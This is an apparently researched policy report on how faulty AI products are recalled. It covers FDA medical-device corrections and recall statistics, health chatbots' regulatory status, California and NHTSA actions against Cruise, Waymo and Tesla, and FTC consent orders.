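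The company then chooses between a correction and a removal. The FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* defines a correction as repairing, modifying, relabeling or inspecting the device where it is, and a removal as taking it somewhere else to do so. In early September 2026, the FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) reported that Boston Scientific was removing leads for a spinal-cord stimulator and that GE HealthCare was correcting its patient-monitoring software by updating the instructions for use.

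The company must report a correction or removal to the FDA within 10 working days of starting it, if the purpose is to reduce a risk to health or to remedy a violation that may pose one (eCFR's *Reports of corrections and removals*). The company does not have to wait for the FDA's response before it acts. Because the deadline runs from the day the company acts, not the day it learns of the fault, a company that investigates a complaint for six months and then reports its correction within a week of starting it has met the deadline.

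### Classification, notice and closure

The FDA evaluates how dangerous the fault is. It considers whether anyone has already been hurt, how likely and how serious further harm would be, and whether some groups, such as children or surgical patients, face a greater risk. It then assigns the recall to a class:

| Recall class | Danger | Hypothetical AI example |
|---|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability of death or serious harm | A program that calculates insulin doses sometimes recommends ten times too much |
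| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | A monitoring program sometimes delays an alert that nurses can also see on another screen |
| III | Harm is unlikely | A scan report shows the wrong software version |

Recall classes are numbered in the opposite order from device classes, so a Class I recall is the most serious kind, while a Class I device carries the least risk.

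The company writes to its customers to identify the product, explain the danger and tell them what to do. The FDA's guidance still recommends telegrams or first-class letters, preferably marked in bold red type. The company agrees with the FDA on how thoroughly to check that customers have acted. It may contact all of them, a sample or, for the least worrying faults, none. When planning the recall, it must also consider whether patients will still be able to get an essential product.

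Every two to four weeks, the company reports how many customers have replied and how many devices it has corrected or recovered. The FDA closes the recall once it decides that the company has made all reasonable efforts and that it is reasonable to assume the product has been corrected or recovered, so a recall may close even if the company has not reached every copy.

### Why most recalls are voluntary

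Almost all device recalls are voluntary. A company that refuses to recall a device risks court action, in which the FDA could seize the products or obtain a consent decree. The company also knows its customers and its product, and can usually start a recall before the FDA has enough evidence to order one. In urgent cases the FDA may ask for a recall.

The FDA can order a recall only if it finds a reasonable probability that the device would cause death or serious harm, and it must first give the company a chance to discuss the matter. The initial order requires the company to stop distributing the device and to tell hospitals and health professionals to stop using it. The company can then ask for a hearing or for a change to the order, and the FDA can amend the order to require a recall.

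The FDA can issue an order only when a fault meets the threshold for a Class I recall. If a company refuses to fix a Class II fault, the FDA has to persuade it or go to court. Regulators in the Fable 5 dispute had no such graded procedure. However, a stop-use order against a hosted AI device would have much the same effect as the June 2026 shutdown.

### Why a software recall is often an update

Recalling a scanner's software usually means updating it, because the hospital can keep the scanner and install a corrected version. RAPS notes that users don't necessarily have to stop using the device.

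The speed of the repair depends on where the software runs. Suppose 300 hospitals each use a program on 20 scans a day, and it misreads one scan in 500, or 12 a day across all the hospitals. If the program runs on the manufacturer's servers and engineers patch it in two days, it misreads 24 scans before the fix. If each hospital has to install the update itself, and they do so at a steady rate over 60 days, it misreads about 360. A letter telling doctors to check the program's results can prevent much of this harm before the update arrives, if they read it.

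The FDA does not count the correction of unreleased stock as a recall, but this exception applies only if the company has not released any of the affected product for sale or use. It should therefore not cover a hosted service that hospitals already use, even if a company argues that the software never leaves its control.

### The DermaSensor recall

DermaSensor makes a device that helps physicians assess possibly cancerous skin lesions. RecallCheck's *FDA Recall #Z-0583-2026* (2025), which republishes FDA data, dates the company's recall to 13 October 2025. The device could fail to meet its specifications and give incorrect results or delay a patient's referral. The recall covered 343 devices, of which nine were affected.

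The public entry has no complaint history, so outsiders can't tell who noticed the fault or how long the company took to act. If DermaSensor started the correction on 13 October, its report to the FDA was due by 27 October. The FDA classified the recall as Class II. A missed skin cancer can be fatal, but the device only supplements a physician's examination, which may be why the FDA did not choose Class I.

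The small number of affected devices suggests that the AI was not at fault. The entry lists a single software version, 3.0.2, and a flaw in its algorithm would probably have affected every device that ran it. A faulty component or calibration in a few devices seems more likely. The company could then find those nine by serial number and leave the other 334 in use. A developer with a faulty model version can rarely leave some copies in use, because every copy has the same weights.

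The recall was still open in April 2026, about six months later. To close it, DermaSensor would have to account for the affected devices and the FDA would have to accept the correction as adequate. Six months seems long for nine devices, though some of that time may have been paperwork after patients were already safe.

### Three studies of AI device recalls

Three studies have compared the FDA's list of AI devices with its recall records. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) looked at how soon recalls happened and whether companies had tested the devices on patients or patient data. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) modelled the time from authorisation to recall. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial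 Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) compared the causes of AI device recalls with those of other device recalls.

| Study | Devices | Recalls | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 950, matched to recalls in November 2024 | 60 devices, 182 recall events | 43.4% of events came within a year of clearance, and 59.3% were still open |
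| Ren and colleagues | 903, authorised by August 2024 | 43 devices | The median time to recall was 458 days |
| Chen and colleagues | 878, authorised by March 2024 | 162 recall events | Manufacturers attributed 42% to software design |

The numbers differ mainly because the researchers counted different things. Lee and colleagues counted every pairing of a recall with a device, so a recall that covered three devices counted as three events. Ren and colleagues counted each recalled device once. Chen and colleagues counted recall events but included only devices that had come through the 510(k) procedure.

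The dates also differ, but an extra three months can hardly explain why Lee and colleagues found 60 recalled devices and Ren and colleagues only 43. The two groups probably matched recalls to devices differently too. Ren and colleagues reused a dataset that Windecker, Baj and colleagues had collected from the FDA's website for *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025).

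### What went wrong with the devices

Of the 182 events that Lee and colleagues counted, 109 involved errors in diagnosis or measurement and covered about 935,000 units. Another 44 involved software or equipment that was slow or stopped working. Most of the rest involved physical or biochemical hazards, which an AI model by itself is unlikely to cause.

Chen and colleagues used the causes manufacturers gave. Software design accounted for 68 (42%) of the 162 recalls of AI devices, compared with 7% of recalls of all 510(k) devices. Manufacturers were still investigating another 37 recalls. Excluding these, software design accounted for 54% of the remaining 125.

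However, "software design" is a broad category. It could mean that the AI misread an image or that ordinary code attached the right result to the wrong patient. The FDA's public data do not separate these faults, so the 42% figure cannot show how often the trained model was the cause.

Updates can cause faults as well as fix them. Manufacturers attributed seven of the 162 recalls to a change in the software's design or to poor control of software changes.

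### Recall-free survival

Recall-free survival is the estimated share of devices not recalled by a given time after clearance. Lee and colleagues estimated it at 96.6% after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. About 8.2% of devices would therefore be recalled within five years, although the researchers found recalls for only 6.3% of the 950 devices they studied.

The two figures differ because many devices were too new to have been on the market for five years. Researchers handle this with the Kaplan–Meier method, which divides time into periods and multiplies the share of devices that get through each one:

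**S = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …**

For each period, n is the number of devices still under observation without a recall, and d is the number of those that companies recall during the period. Suppose companies recall four of 100 devices in the first year. Another 46 have been on the market for only a year, so researchers can follow just 50 into the second year, when companies recall one. Recall-free survival after two years is 0.96 × 0.98, or about 94.1%. Dividing five recalls by 100 devices would give a recall rate of 5% and suggest survival of 95%, because it treats the 46 newer devices as if they had completed a second year without a recall.

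The risk of recall in Lee and colleagues' data falls with time. About 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year. Of those that didn't, about 3.2% had one in the next two years, and of those still without one after three years, about 1.8% had one in the two years after that. The later figures are less certain because fewer devices had been on the market that long.

Lee and colleagues report that the share of recall events in the first year was about double the rate for all 510(k) devices, and suggest that the procedure may miss early failures of AI. It may, but the comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Windecker and colleagues found that the number of authorised AI devices has grown exponentially, so many are recent, and a device that has been on sale for only a year can't yet have had a late recall. For the same reason, the median of 458 days in Ren and colleagues' study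 may rise as the devices age.

An early recall is better than a late one if the fault was there from the start. A design fault in a device recalled after the median time of 15 months could have affected patients for that whole period.

### Whether clinical testing prevents recalls

The 510(k) procedure does not require a company to test a device on patients before selling it. Windecker and colleagues found reports of clinical studies for 505 of 903 AI devices, and only 12 of those studies were randomised trials.

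Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for devices with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 5% of devices with reported validation were recalled, their odds would be 5 to 95. Multiplying by 2.8 gives odds of 14 to 95, so about 13% of devices without reported validation would be recalled.

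Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. These companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push them to launch products too quickly. Another possible explanation is that large companies sell more scanners and other equipment to more hospitals, so more faults occur and more people are there to notice them. The statistical model did not adjust for the number of units sold or for whether a device included hardware.

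Hardware seems to greatly affect how likely a device is to be recalled. In Ren and colleagues' data, companies had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only devices.

Ren and colleagues estimated hazard ratios, which compare how quickly recalls occur in two groups. A ratio of 2 means recalls happen at twice the rate in one group as in the other, and a ratio of 1 means the rates are equal. Their 95% credible intervals give the range that probably contains the true ratio.

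| Feature of the device | Hazard ratio | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combines software with hardware | 4.45 | 1.92 to 10.66 |
| Safety notices in Europe only | 4.28 | 1.01 to 13.10 |
| Reports of problems with how people used it | 3.33 | 0.97 to 10.71 |
| Problem reports with too little information | 3.09 | 0.90 to 12.87 |
| Safety reports in both the US and Europe | 2.77 | 0.87 to 14.28 |
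| No information on whether a clinical study took place | 1.39 | 0.84 to 3.52 |

The last four intervals include 1, so the data are compatible with no difference. Ren and colleagues still treated these features as risk factors because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1. They had 43 recalled devices and more than 30 features to examine, so a stricter standard would have left them with few results.

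The apparent benefit of clinical studies also shrinks when the model accounts for other features. Companies had recalled 2.6% of devices with a reported study and 7.8% of those without one. For a typical radiology device with no safety reports, the estimated risk of a recall within a year is 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without. Both estimates are very uncertain.

Clinical testing probably prevents some recalls, because it gives a company a chance to find faults before patients are at risk. But neither study can show how many, because companies that test their devices may also be more careful in other ways, and some may have run tests they did not publish. Lee and colleagues propose requiring studies on patients, or issuing clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data. An expiring clearance would be particularly useful for software, since the company could collect the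 data while the device was in limited use.

### Repairs that the statistics miss

A company does not have to report an update that improves a device without reducing a risk to health or remedying a violation. It must record the change and its reason for not reporting it, but the public does not see this record. The company first decides whether an update must be reported, and it has some reason to call a safety fix an improvement, because a recall may worry customers and investors.

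Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their figures leave out software updates that companies did not label as recalls. This may partly explain why so few purely software devices appear in the recall data. Software may also fail less often, since it has no parts to break or overheat. Public records are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

A low recall count may therefore mean that a company makes reliable devices or that it reports little. Open recalls are also ambiguous, because some hospitals may still be using the faulty version while others may have installed the fix long before the FDA closes the case. In Lee and colleagues' data, 108 recall events were still open, 20 of them after more than three years.

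The counts also don't show how many devices left the market, because many recalls are corrections that leave the device in use. Ren and colleagues nevertheless describe the recalled devices as "formally withdrawn from the market".

### Updates that the FDA approves in advance

The FDA's system is designed for devices that stay largely the same after authorisation. A company that wants to make a significant change generally has to submit the device for review again. This suits a hip implant better than an AI program that its maker regularly retrains.

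In a predetermined change control plan, a company describes the changes it intends to make to a device and how it will test the result. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without another submission, as long as the device remains safe and effective. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019 and accepted the first plans as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress gave the plans a clear legal basis in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI devices in August 2025.

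For example, a company might expect its chest X-ray program to perform worse on images from new scanners. Its plan could allow it to retrain the program on such images if the new version finds at least 95% of collapsed lungs in a fixed set of test images and raises no more false alarms than before. When a hospital buys a new scanner and complains about missed cases, the company can retrain the program, test it and release the update without waiting for the FDA.

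There appears to be no published evidence on whether these plans speed up repairs. They should help with faults that a company foresaw, as in this example, but the most dangerous faults are often unexpected. If the program starts assigning results to the wrong patients, for instance, a plan will help only if it happens to cover that kind of change.

Even a suitable plan shortens only the last stage of a repair. The company still has to notice the fault and, if patients are at risk, report the correction. In the meantime it can warn users, switch off the affected function or go back to an earlier authorised version. A plan could also lead to more frequent updates, each of which might introduce a new fault.

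### Why most health chatbots fall outside the system

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare four days later, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Both let people connect their medical records to a chatbot. HMP Global reports that, according to OpenAI, more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. If one in 100,000 of them received a dangerously wrong answer, 2,300 people would be affected each week.

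General chatbots mostly avoid device regulation because whether a product counts as a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do. Knowing that people use its chatbot for medical advice is not enough on its own to make a company's chatbot a device. The company would have to promote or encourage that use, as the law firm Mintz (2023) explains. A general chatbot that can discuss a rash is therefore in a different legal position from an app that its maker advertises for diagnosing rashes, even if both run on the same model.

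The exclusion for software that advises health professionals does not cover a chatbot for patients. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's device policies still apply to software for patients and caregivers that meets the definition of a device. OpenAI states that ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis, but the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that such a statement is not enough to escape regulation. The argument is fairly strong for ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI promotes as a way for patients to understand test results using their own records, but weaker for ordinary ChatGPT.

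The FDA has also shown little interest in testing the boundary between chatbots and medical devices. In January 2026, Marty Makary, then its commissioner, said of products that simply provide information, such as ChatGPT and Google, that "we're not going to outrun that lion" (Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*). He did not want the agency to shut down a chatbot over one inaccurate result. Courts have not settled when a chatbot becomes a medical device, according to Law360.

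### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Its paper proposes judging risk by how far the software directs or takes action and how much harm a wrong answer could do. An app that explains what cholesterol is would rank low on both, while an agent that changes a patient's insulin dose would rank high.

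The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices doesn't change any rules. The agency's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes it as neither guidance nor a proposal for new policy. Covington points out that the paper also does not address which generative AI functions are devices. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency had received more than 500 comments by early November. Key guidance took years to arrive after the FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices, in 2019.

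The paper raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards. No company could test every question that generative AI might receive, so some faults will appear only in use. But this approach would make recalls more important, and recall data are a poor measure of how quickly companies find and fix software faults. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards were already "looser than they should be".

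Sources disagree about whether the FDA has authorised any generative AI devices. The health department told MedTech Dive that it had not. But in June, according to McGuireWoods, the company UpDoc announced FDA clearance for software with language models that talk to patients. Both statements could be true if the FDA cleared some other function of the product and did not regard the language model as part of the device.

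### If a chatbot were a device

If medical device rules had applied to OpenAI's correction of GPT-4o in April 2025, a report to the FDA would have been due by 9 May, because OpenAI first altered the model's instructions on Sunday 27 April. The company published its detailed account on 2 May, a week before that deadline. The FDA would also have classified the recall and decided when to close it, but none of this would have made the rollback faster.

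Device rules would mainly have required OpenAI to report the fault. A company whose chatbot has a less visible fault can currently change the chatbot's instructions without telling anyone, even if some users have already followed dangerous medical advice. If companies had to report such faults, the FDA could warn those users and look for the same fault in other chatbots.

Review before release would be the greater burden. The FDA might have had to examine every major update to GPT-4o, and reviews could also delay safety improvements.

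Lawmakers could require reports and recalls without requiring this review. US law already requires every device maker to report adverse events and lets the FDA exempt types of Class II device from the 510(k) procedure, as the Congressional Research Service explains. If similar rules applied to chatbots that their makers promote for health, developers could patch faults quickly, and regulators would at least learn that the faults had existed.

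### Devices built on another company's model

A medical device company may build its product on a model from OpenAI, Google or another developer. The FDA expects the device company to evaluate the finished product, and that company would also be responsible for a recall, but the model's developer controls the weights. Under the FDA's proposal, model developers could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about their models, and device companies could then refer to that information in their own applications.

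An update to the underlying model could change a medical device overnight. A device that uses a dated version keeps the same model until the developer retires that version. The device company then has to test a replacement and may need a new authorisation. The 15 days' notice that OpenAI gave before it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT would probably be too short for this. In an emergency shutdown like that of Fable 5, a hospital could lose the device with no warning. The FDA has asked for suggestions on how contracts and technical controls could help device companies detect and respond to such changes.

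A device company can avoid these interruptions by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but it then has to watch for faults that others discover in the model and correct them itself.

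## Permits and software recalls for self-driving cars

A company that runs driverless taxis in California answers to both state and federal regulators. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits that allow the cars on the road, and it can suspend them immediately, before a full hearing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, oversees recalls of vehicles with safety defects, including software faults.

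### California's permits

California has separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them for public use. To deploy its cars, a company must state where and in what conditions they are designed to drive. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the deployment permit if it is satisfied that the cars do not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury, according to a letter from the state's utilities commission, CPUC (2026). The commission also has powers over self-driving cars. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) describes the two agencies' powers as overlapping.

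California added a much narrower measure in rules it adopted in April 2026. Local officials can tell companies to keep driverless cars out of an area during an emergency, and any car already inside has to leave. A company whose cars don't comply may have its permit restricted or suspended, according to Sierra Daily News.

### From a crash report to a recall

Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. NHTSA does not approve cars before they go on sale, but looks for defects afterwards. Since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. On 23 January 2026, a driverless car from Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, struck a child near a school. According to NHTSA, Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later.

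Crash reports miss dangerous driving that does not end in a crash. For those cases, NHTSA depends on complaints, police citations and videos people post online.

If NHTSA suspects a defect, it opens a preliminary evaluation and asks the company for data. It may then carry out a longer engineering analysis and ask for a recall. If the company refuses, the agency can order one, but it must first give the company a chance to respond, so companies usually recall the vehicles themselves. A company that decides its vehicles have a safety defect has five working days to tell NHTSA. As with medical devices, the deadline runs from the company's decision rather than from the first sign of a problem. The company must also notify owners and repair the vehicles free of charge.

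The repair for a software fault is often an over-the-air update, which the car downloads through its own internet connection. NHTSA can later open a recall query to check whether the repair worked.

### The Cruise crash and what regulators saw

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software then misread the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

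| Date | What happened | Days since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2023 | Cruise meets officials and plays a video of the crash | 1 |
| 13 October | The DMV receives the full video | 11 |
| 24 October | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits | 22 |
| 26 October | Cruise stops driverless service across the United States | 24 |
| 7 November | Cruise files a recall of 950 vehicles | 36 |
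| 10 December 2024 | General Motors stops funding Cruise's taxi service | 435 |

Cruise and the DMV disagreed about how much of the video Cruise had shown at the meeting on 3 October. The DMV said it had seen the car hit the woman and stop, but not the dragging, which it learned about from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later concluded that staff had tried to play all of it but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. Staff knew about the dragging and did not mention it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its crash reports to NHTSA.

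The California DMV's suspension of Cruise took effect the day the agency announced it. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives several grounds, including that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV set no end date but gave Cruise steps to complete before applying for reinstatement. Cruise could continue testing with a safety driver.

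The DMV's order did not need court approval, so the agency could act within a day of deciding. Cruise had five days to appeal. The DMV took 22 days to decide, and for half of that time it did not have the full video. A regulator that relies on a company's account of an accident will act more slowly if the company withholds information.

The order applied only in California. Cruise could legally have continued in Texas and Arizona, where the cars had the same fault, but the company chose to stop everywhere.

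### Cruise's recall and exit

Cruise's driverless cars were already off the road when it filed its recall, so the recall prevented no immediate harm. It did publicly commit the company to installing new software before driverless service resumed. The software was meant to keep a car still after this kind of collision.

Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven a little over 5 million miles without a driver. If that estimate was right, the chance of at least one such crash over 5 million miles was between about 5% and 39%. So several years of careful road testing could easily have missed the fault.

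The update also dealt with only part of the DMV's complaint, because it could make the cars safer after a collision but could not restore the regulator's trust in what Cruise told it. Within three months of the crash, Cruise lost its chief executive and cut about 900 jobs. It resumed some driving in other states with people behind the wheel, but never got its California driverless permits back. When General Motors gave up on the service, it cited the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. The suspension probably contributed to that decision, since it stopped Cruise from earning money in its main market while Waymo kept growing there.

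### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo has recalled software several times, usually for its whole driverless fleet or close to it. In two early cases, it had finished the repair weeks or months before it filed. It recalled 444 cars in February 2024 because they had misjudged the path of a towed pickup truck, and 1,212 in May 2025 because they could hit gates and chains. The main recalls since then are:

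| Fault | Vehicles | Software repair | Recall | Did it happen again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | 5–17 November 2025 | Filed 10 December 2025 | Yes, and NHTSA is investigating |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 16–29 June 2026 | Decided 8 June 2026 | Similar incidents by November |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Not ready | November 2026 | Waymo has stopped freeway driving |
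| Not staying stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | Before the filing | November 2026 | Too early to tell |

The school bus fault came from a software update that Waymo released in August 2025. The update added a new way of predicting what other road users would do. Combined with an older feature that stops Waymo's cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, it meant that the software in some cars treated them as blocking a stopped bus, so they drove on while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, gives an unusually full chronology.

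The first known case of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus was on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car doing this as children got off. The agency thought other cases were likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week (NHTSA). Waymo's engineers found the cause that month. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release a fix before the next scheduled update, and every affected car had it by 17 November, 56 days after the first known case.

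Waymo took 18 of those days to carry out the committee's decision. The fault had first appeared in the August release, so Waymo could in principle have rolled back to the previous version while it prepared the repair. That might have been quicker, but it would also have removed any improvements in the August release.

Waymo did not immediately call the repair a recall. On 24 November Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, emailed to ask whether the company had a fix and whether it planned to file a recall. Waymo's safety board decided on 2 December to file one, after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The human rate is a reasonable guide to how urgent a fault is, but a poor reason to tolerate one, because a software repair can correct thousands of cars in days, which is impossible with human drivers.

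### Whether the school bus repair worked

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The incidents include some in Austin in January 2026 that the NTSB is also investigating.

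This does not prove that the repair failed, because the faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before 17 November 2025, and much more time has passed since. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the two months before the repair and 30 in the following year. Then 60% would have come after the repair, even though the monthly rate had fallen from 10 to 2.5. NHTSA keeps the real total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

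Waymo, however, says it has greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March. If incidents also stopped then, the 30 in the example would fall within about four months, at 7.5 a month. That would be a much smaller improvement, and it would suggest that later updates did more than the one in the recall.

NHTSA can investigate whether the repair worked partly because Waymo's recall filing describes the fault, the repair and the date by which every car had it. The agency can compare what happened before and after that date. If Waymo had repaired the cars without a filing, outsiders would have had no stated remedy to check. But NHTSA's query began almost a year after the repair, and Waymo's cars kept running in the meantime.

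Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and had asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when school buses were on the road. Five of the violations came after Waymo wrote on 5 November about its updates, according to TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, though some cars did not yet have the repair. Texas did not then require a permit like California's, and its law stops local governments from regulating driverless cars. The district could write letters and issue $300 tickets, but it had no permit to suspend.

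### California's freeway ban

Waymo's freeway problems in 2026 show what a state with a permit system can do. In April, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and this time it also decided on a recall, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

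NHTSA acknowledged the recall while Waymo was still developing the new software, and the freeway restriction protected people in the meantime. Waymo did much the same in April, when an empty car drove into a flooded road. It added weather restrictions that day and started a recall four days later, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. Temporarily limiting where the cars can go is equivalent to blocking one kind of request to a chatbot while engineers retrain it.

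Freeway service returned on 25 June, after 37 days, with software meant to recognise construction zones better and slow down in them. But Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. None caused a collision or injury. In one widely shared video from 6 November, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

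The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November. It found an "imminent hazard to public safety", particularly for construction workers, and the ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The department said the incidents had continued despite the restrictions and repairs made after 18 May, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports.

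The DMV's order came six days after three cars entered a construction zone near Burlingame, whereas NHTSA's query came nearly a year after Waymo's school bus repair. The DMV could act on much less evidence because it was deciding only whether the cars should be on freeways that week, while NHTSA was asking whether a repair had worked.

The freeway ban was also far narrower than Cruise's suspension. Waymo's cars could still use ordinary streets, so most passengers kept their service, though some trips would take longer. Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is even roughly right, removing the whole fleet would put some passengers into more dangerous cars, while a freeway ban only takes Waymo's cars off the roads where the fault occurred.

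As with Cruise, the order applied only in California, and the company went further. Waymo withdrew from freeways in all its markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that it had offered freeway trips in only five of its 13 areas. Days later, Waymo filed the two November recalls, according to *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026). One covers the closed lanes, with the freeway halt as an interim measure until the software is ready.

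### Tesla's recall of Autopilot

A software recall is harder for Tesla to complete than for Waymo, because Tesla sells its cars to the public, while Waymo owns all its cars and can update every one.

Tesla's Autopilot can steer and control speed, but the driver has to stay attentive and take over when necessary. Because a human remains in charge, the cars do not need a driverless permit. In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles. On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States. NHTSA had concluded that Autopilot did too little to make sure drivers paid attention. Tesla disputed this but agreed to the recall, and began sending out a software update with more prominent warnings and a way to suspend Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored them.

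In April 2024 NHTSA opened a query into whether the update was adequate. It knew of 20 crashes involving cars that already had the new software, and it noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. More than a year later, the agency had not announced a conclusion.

Twenty crashes among two million cars are little evidence about the update without the earlier crash rate for comparison. Some crashes would probably happen even with a good remedy, because no warning makes every driver pay attention. The opt-in is a more serious weakness, because a recall can reach every car and still leave the dangerous behaviour available to the drivers most likely to want it. AI models have the same problem when users can switch off a filter.

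### The dispute over the word "recall"

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has called the word "recall" for an over-the-air update "anachronistic". The objection has some merit, because most people associate a recall with a dangerous product that has to go back to the dealer, while an owner whose car updates overnight may not notice. Readers of a headline about Waymo recalling a "massive autonomous fleet" could think that thousands of cars had left the road, when the cars had received new restrictions. If every update produces such a headline, people may also start to ignore recalls that require them to stop driving.

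NHTSA holds that a company must file a recall for a safety defect even if it fixes the defect with a software update. The agency told Tesla this in October 2021, after Tesla had recently changed how Autopilot detected emergency lights without filing a recall. Tesla made the change while NHTSA was investigating crashes into emergency vehicles.

NHTSA has the better argument about the duty to file, as the school bus case shows, but Musk has the better argument about the name. Congress could call these repairs "safety updates" and keep the public report, the free repair and NHTSA's power to check the result. However, a milder name could make a serious fault easier to overlook, and a company that wants to avoid bad publicity has good reason to prefer it.

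Recall law requires companies to notify owners, and Waymo is the only owner of its cars. Waymo therefore stated in its school bus report that it did not need to send any notices, even though thousands of passengers had ridden in cars with the fault. Changing the name "recall" would not fix this gap. Users of a hosted chatbot are in the same position as those passengers because the developer owns every copy of the model, so a recall law for AI models would have to require notice to users.

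## Consent decrees, injunctions and orders to delete a model

Most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary, and each deals with a particular fault. A regulator that distrusts a company, or wants to control its conduct for years, needs an order it can enforce. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has used settlements to ban AI products and make companies destroy trained models. State attorneys general are now asking courts to restrict ChatGPT.

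### Decrees, consent orders and injunctions

A consent decree is a settlement that a judge enters as a court order. A consent order is a settlement that an agency issues itself, without a judge. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a judge can impose one on a company that doesn't settle.

| | Consent decree | Agency consent order | Contested injunction |
|---|---|---|---|
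| Who must agree | The company, the other side and the judge | The company and a majority of the agency's commissioners | Only the judge |
| Who supervises | The court, often with help from an outside monitor | The agency | The court |
| How long it lasts | As long as its terms provide, often many years | Usually 20 years at the FTC | Until the end of the trial if preliminary, or until a judge changes it if permanent |
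| Penalty for breach | Contempt of court, which can mean fines or even jail | At the FTC, more than $50,000 per violation, through a court | Contempt of court |

A company that settles usually admits nothing and avoids the risk of a trial. The government gets its terms sooner, sometimes including ones a judge might not have imposed. But nobody tests the evidence, so outsiders may never learn whether the accusations were true.

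When a company keeps breaking an FTC order, each day can count as a separate violation. At $50,000 a day, a company that kept a model for 100 days past the deletion deadline might owe about $5 million, possibly less than the model earned in that time. The total can be much larger when a breach affects many customers. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken a 2012 privacy order.

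### How an FTC case proceeds

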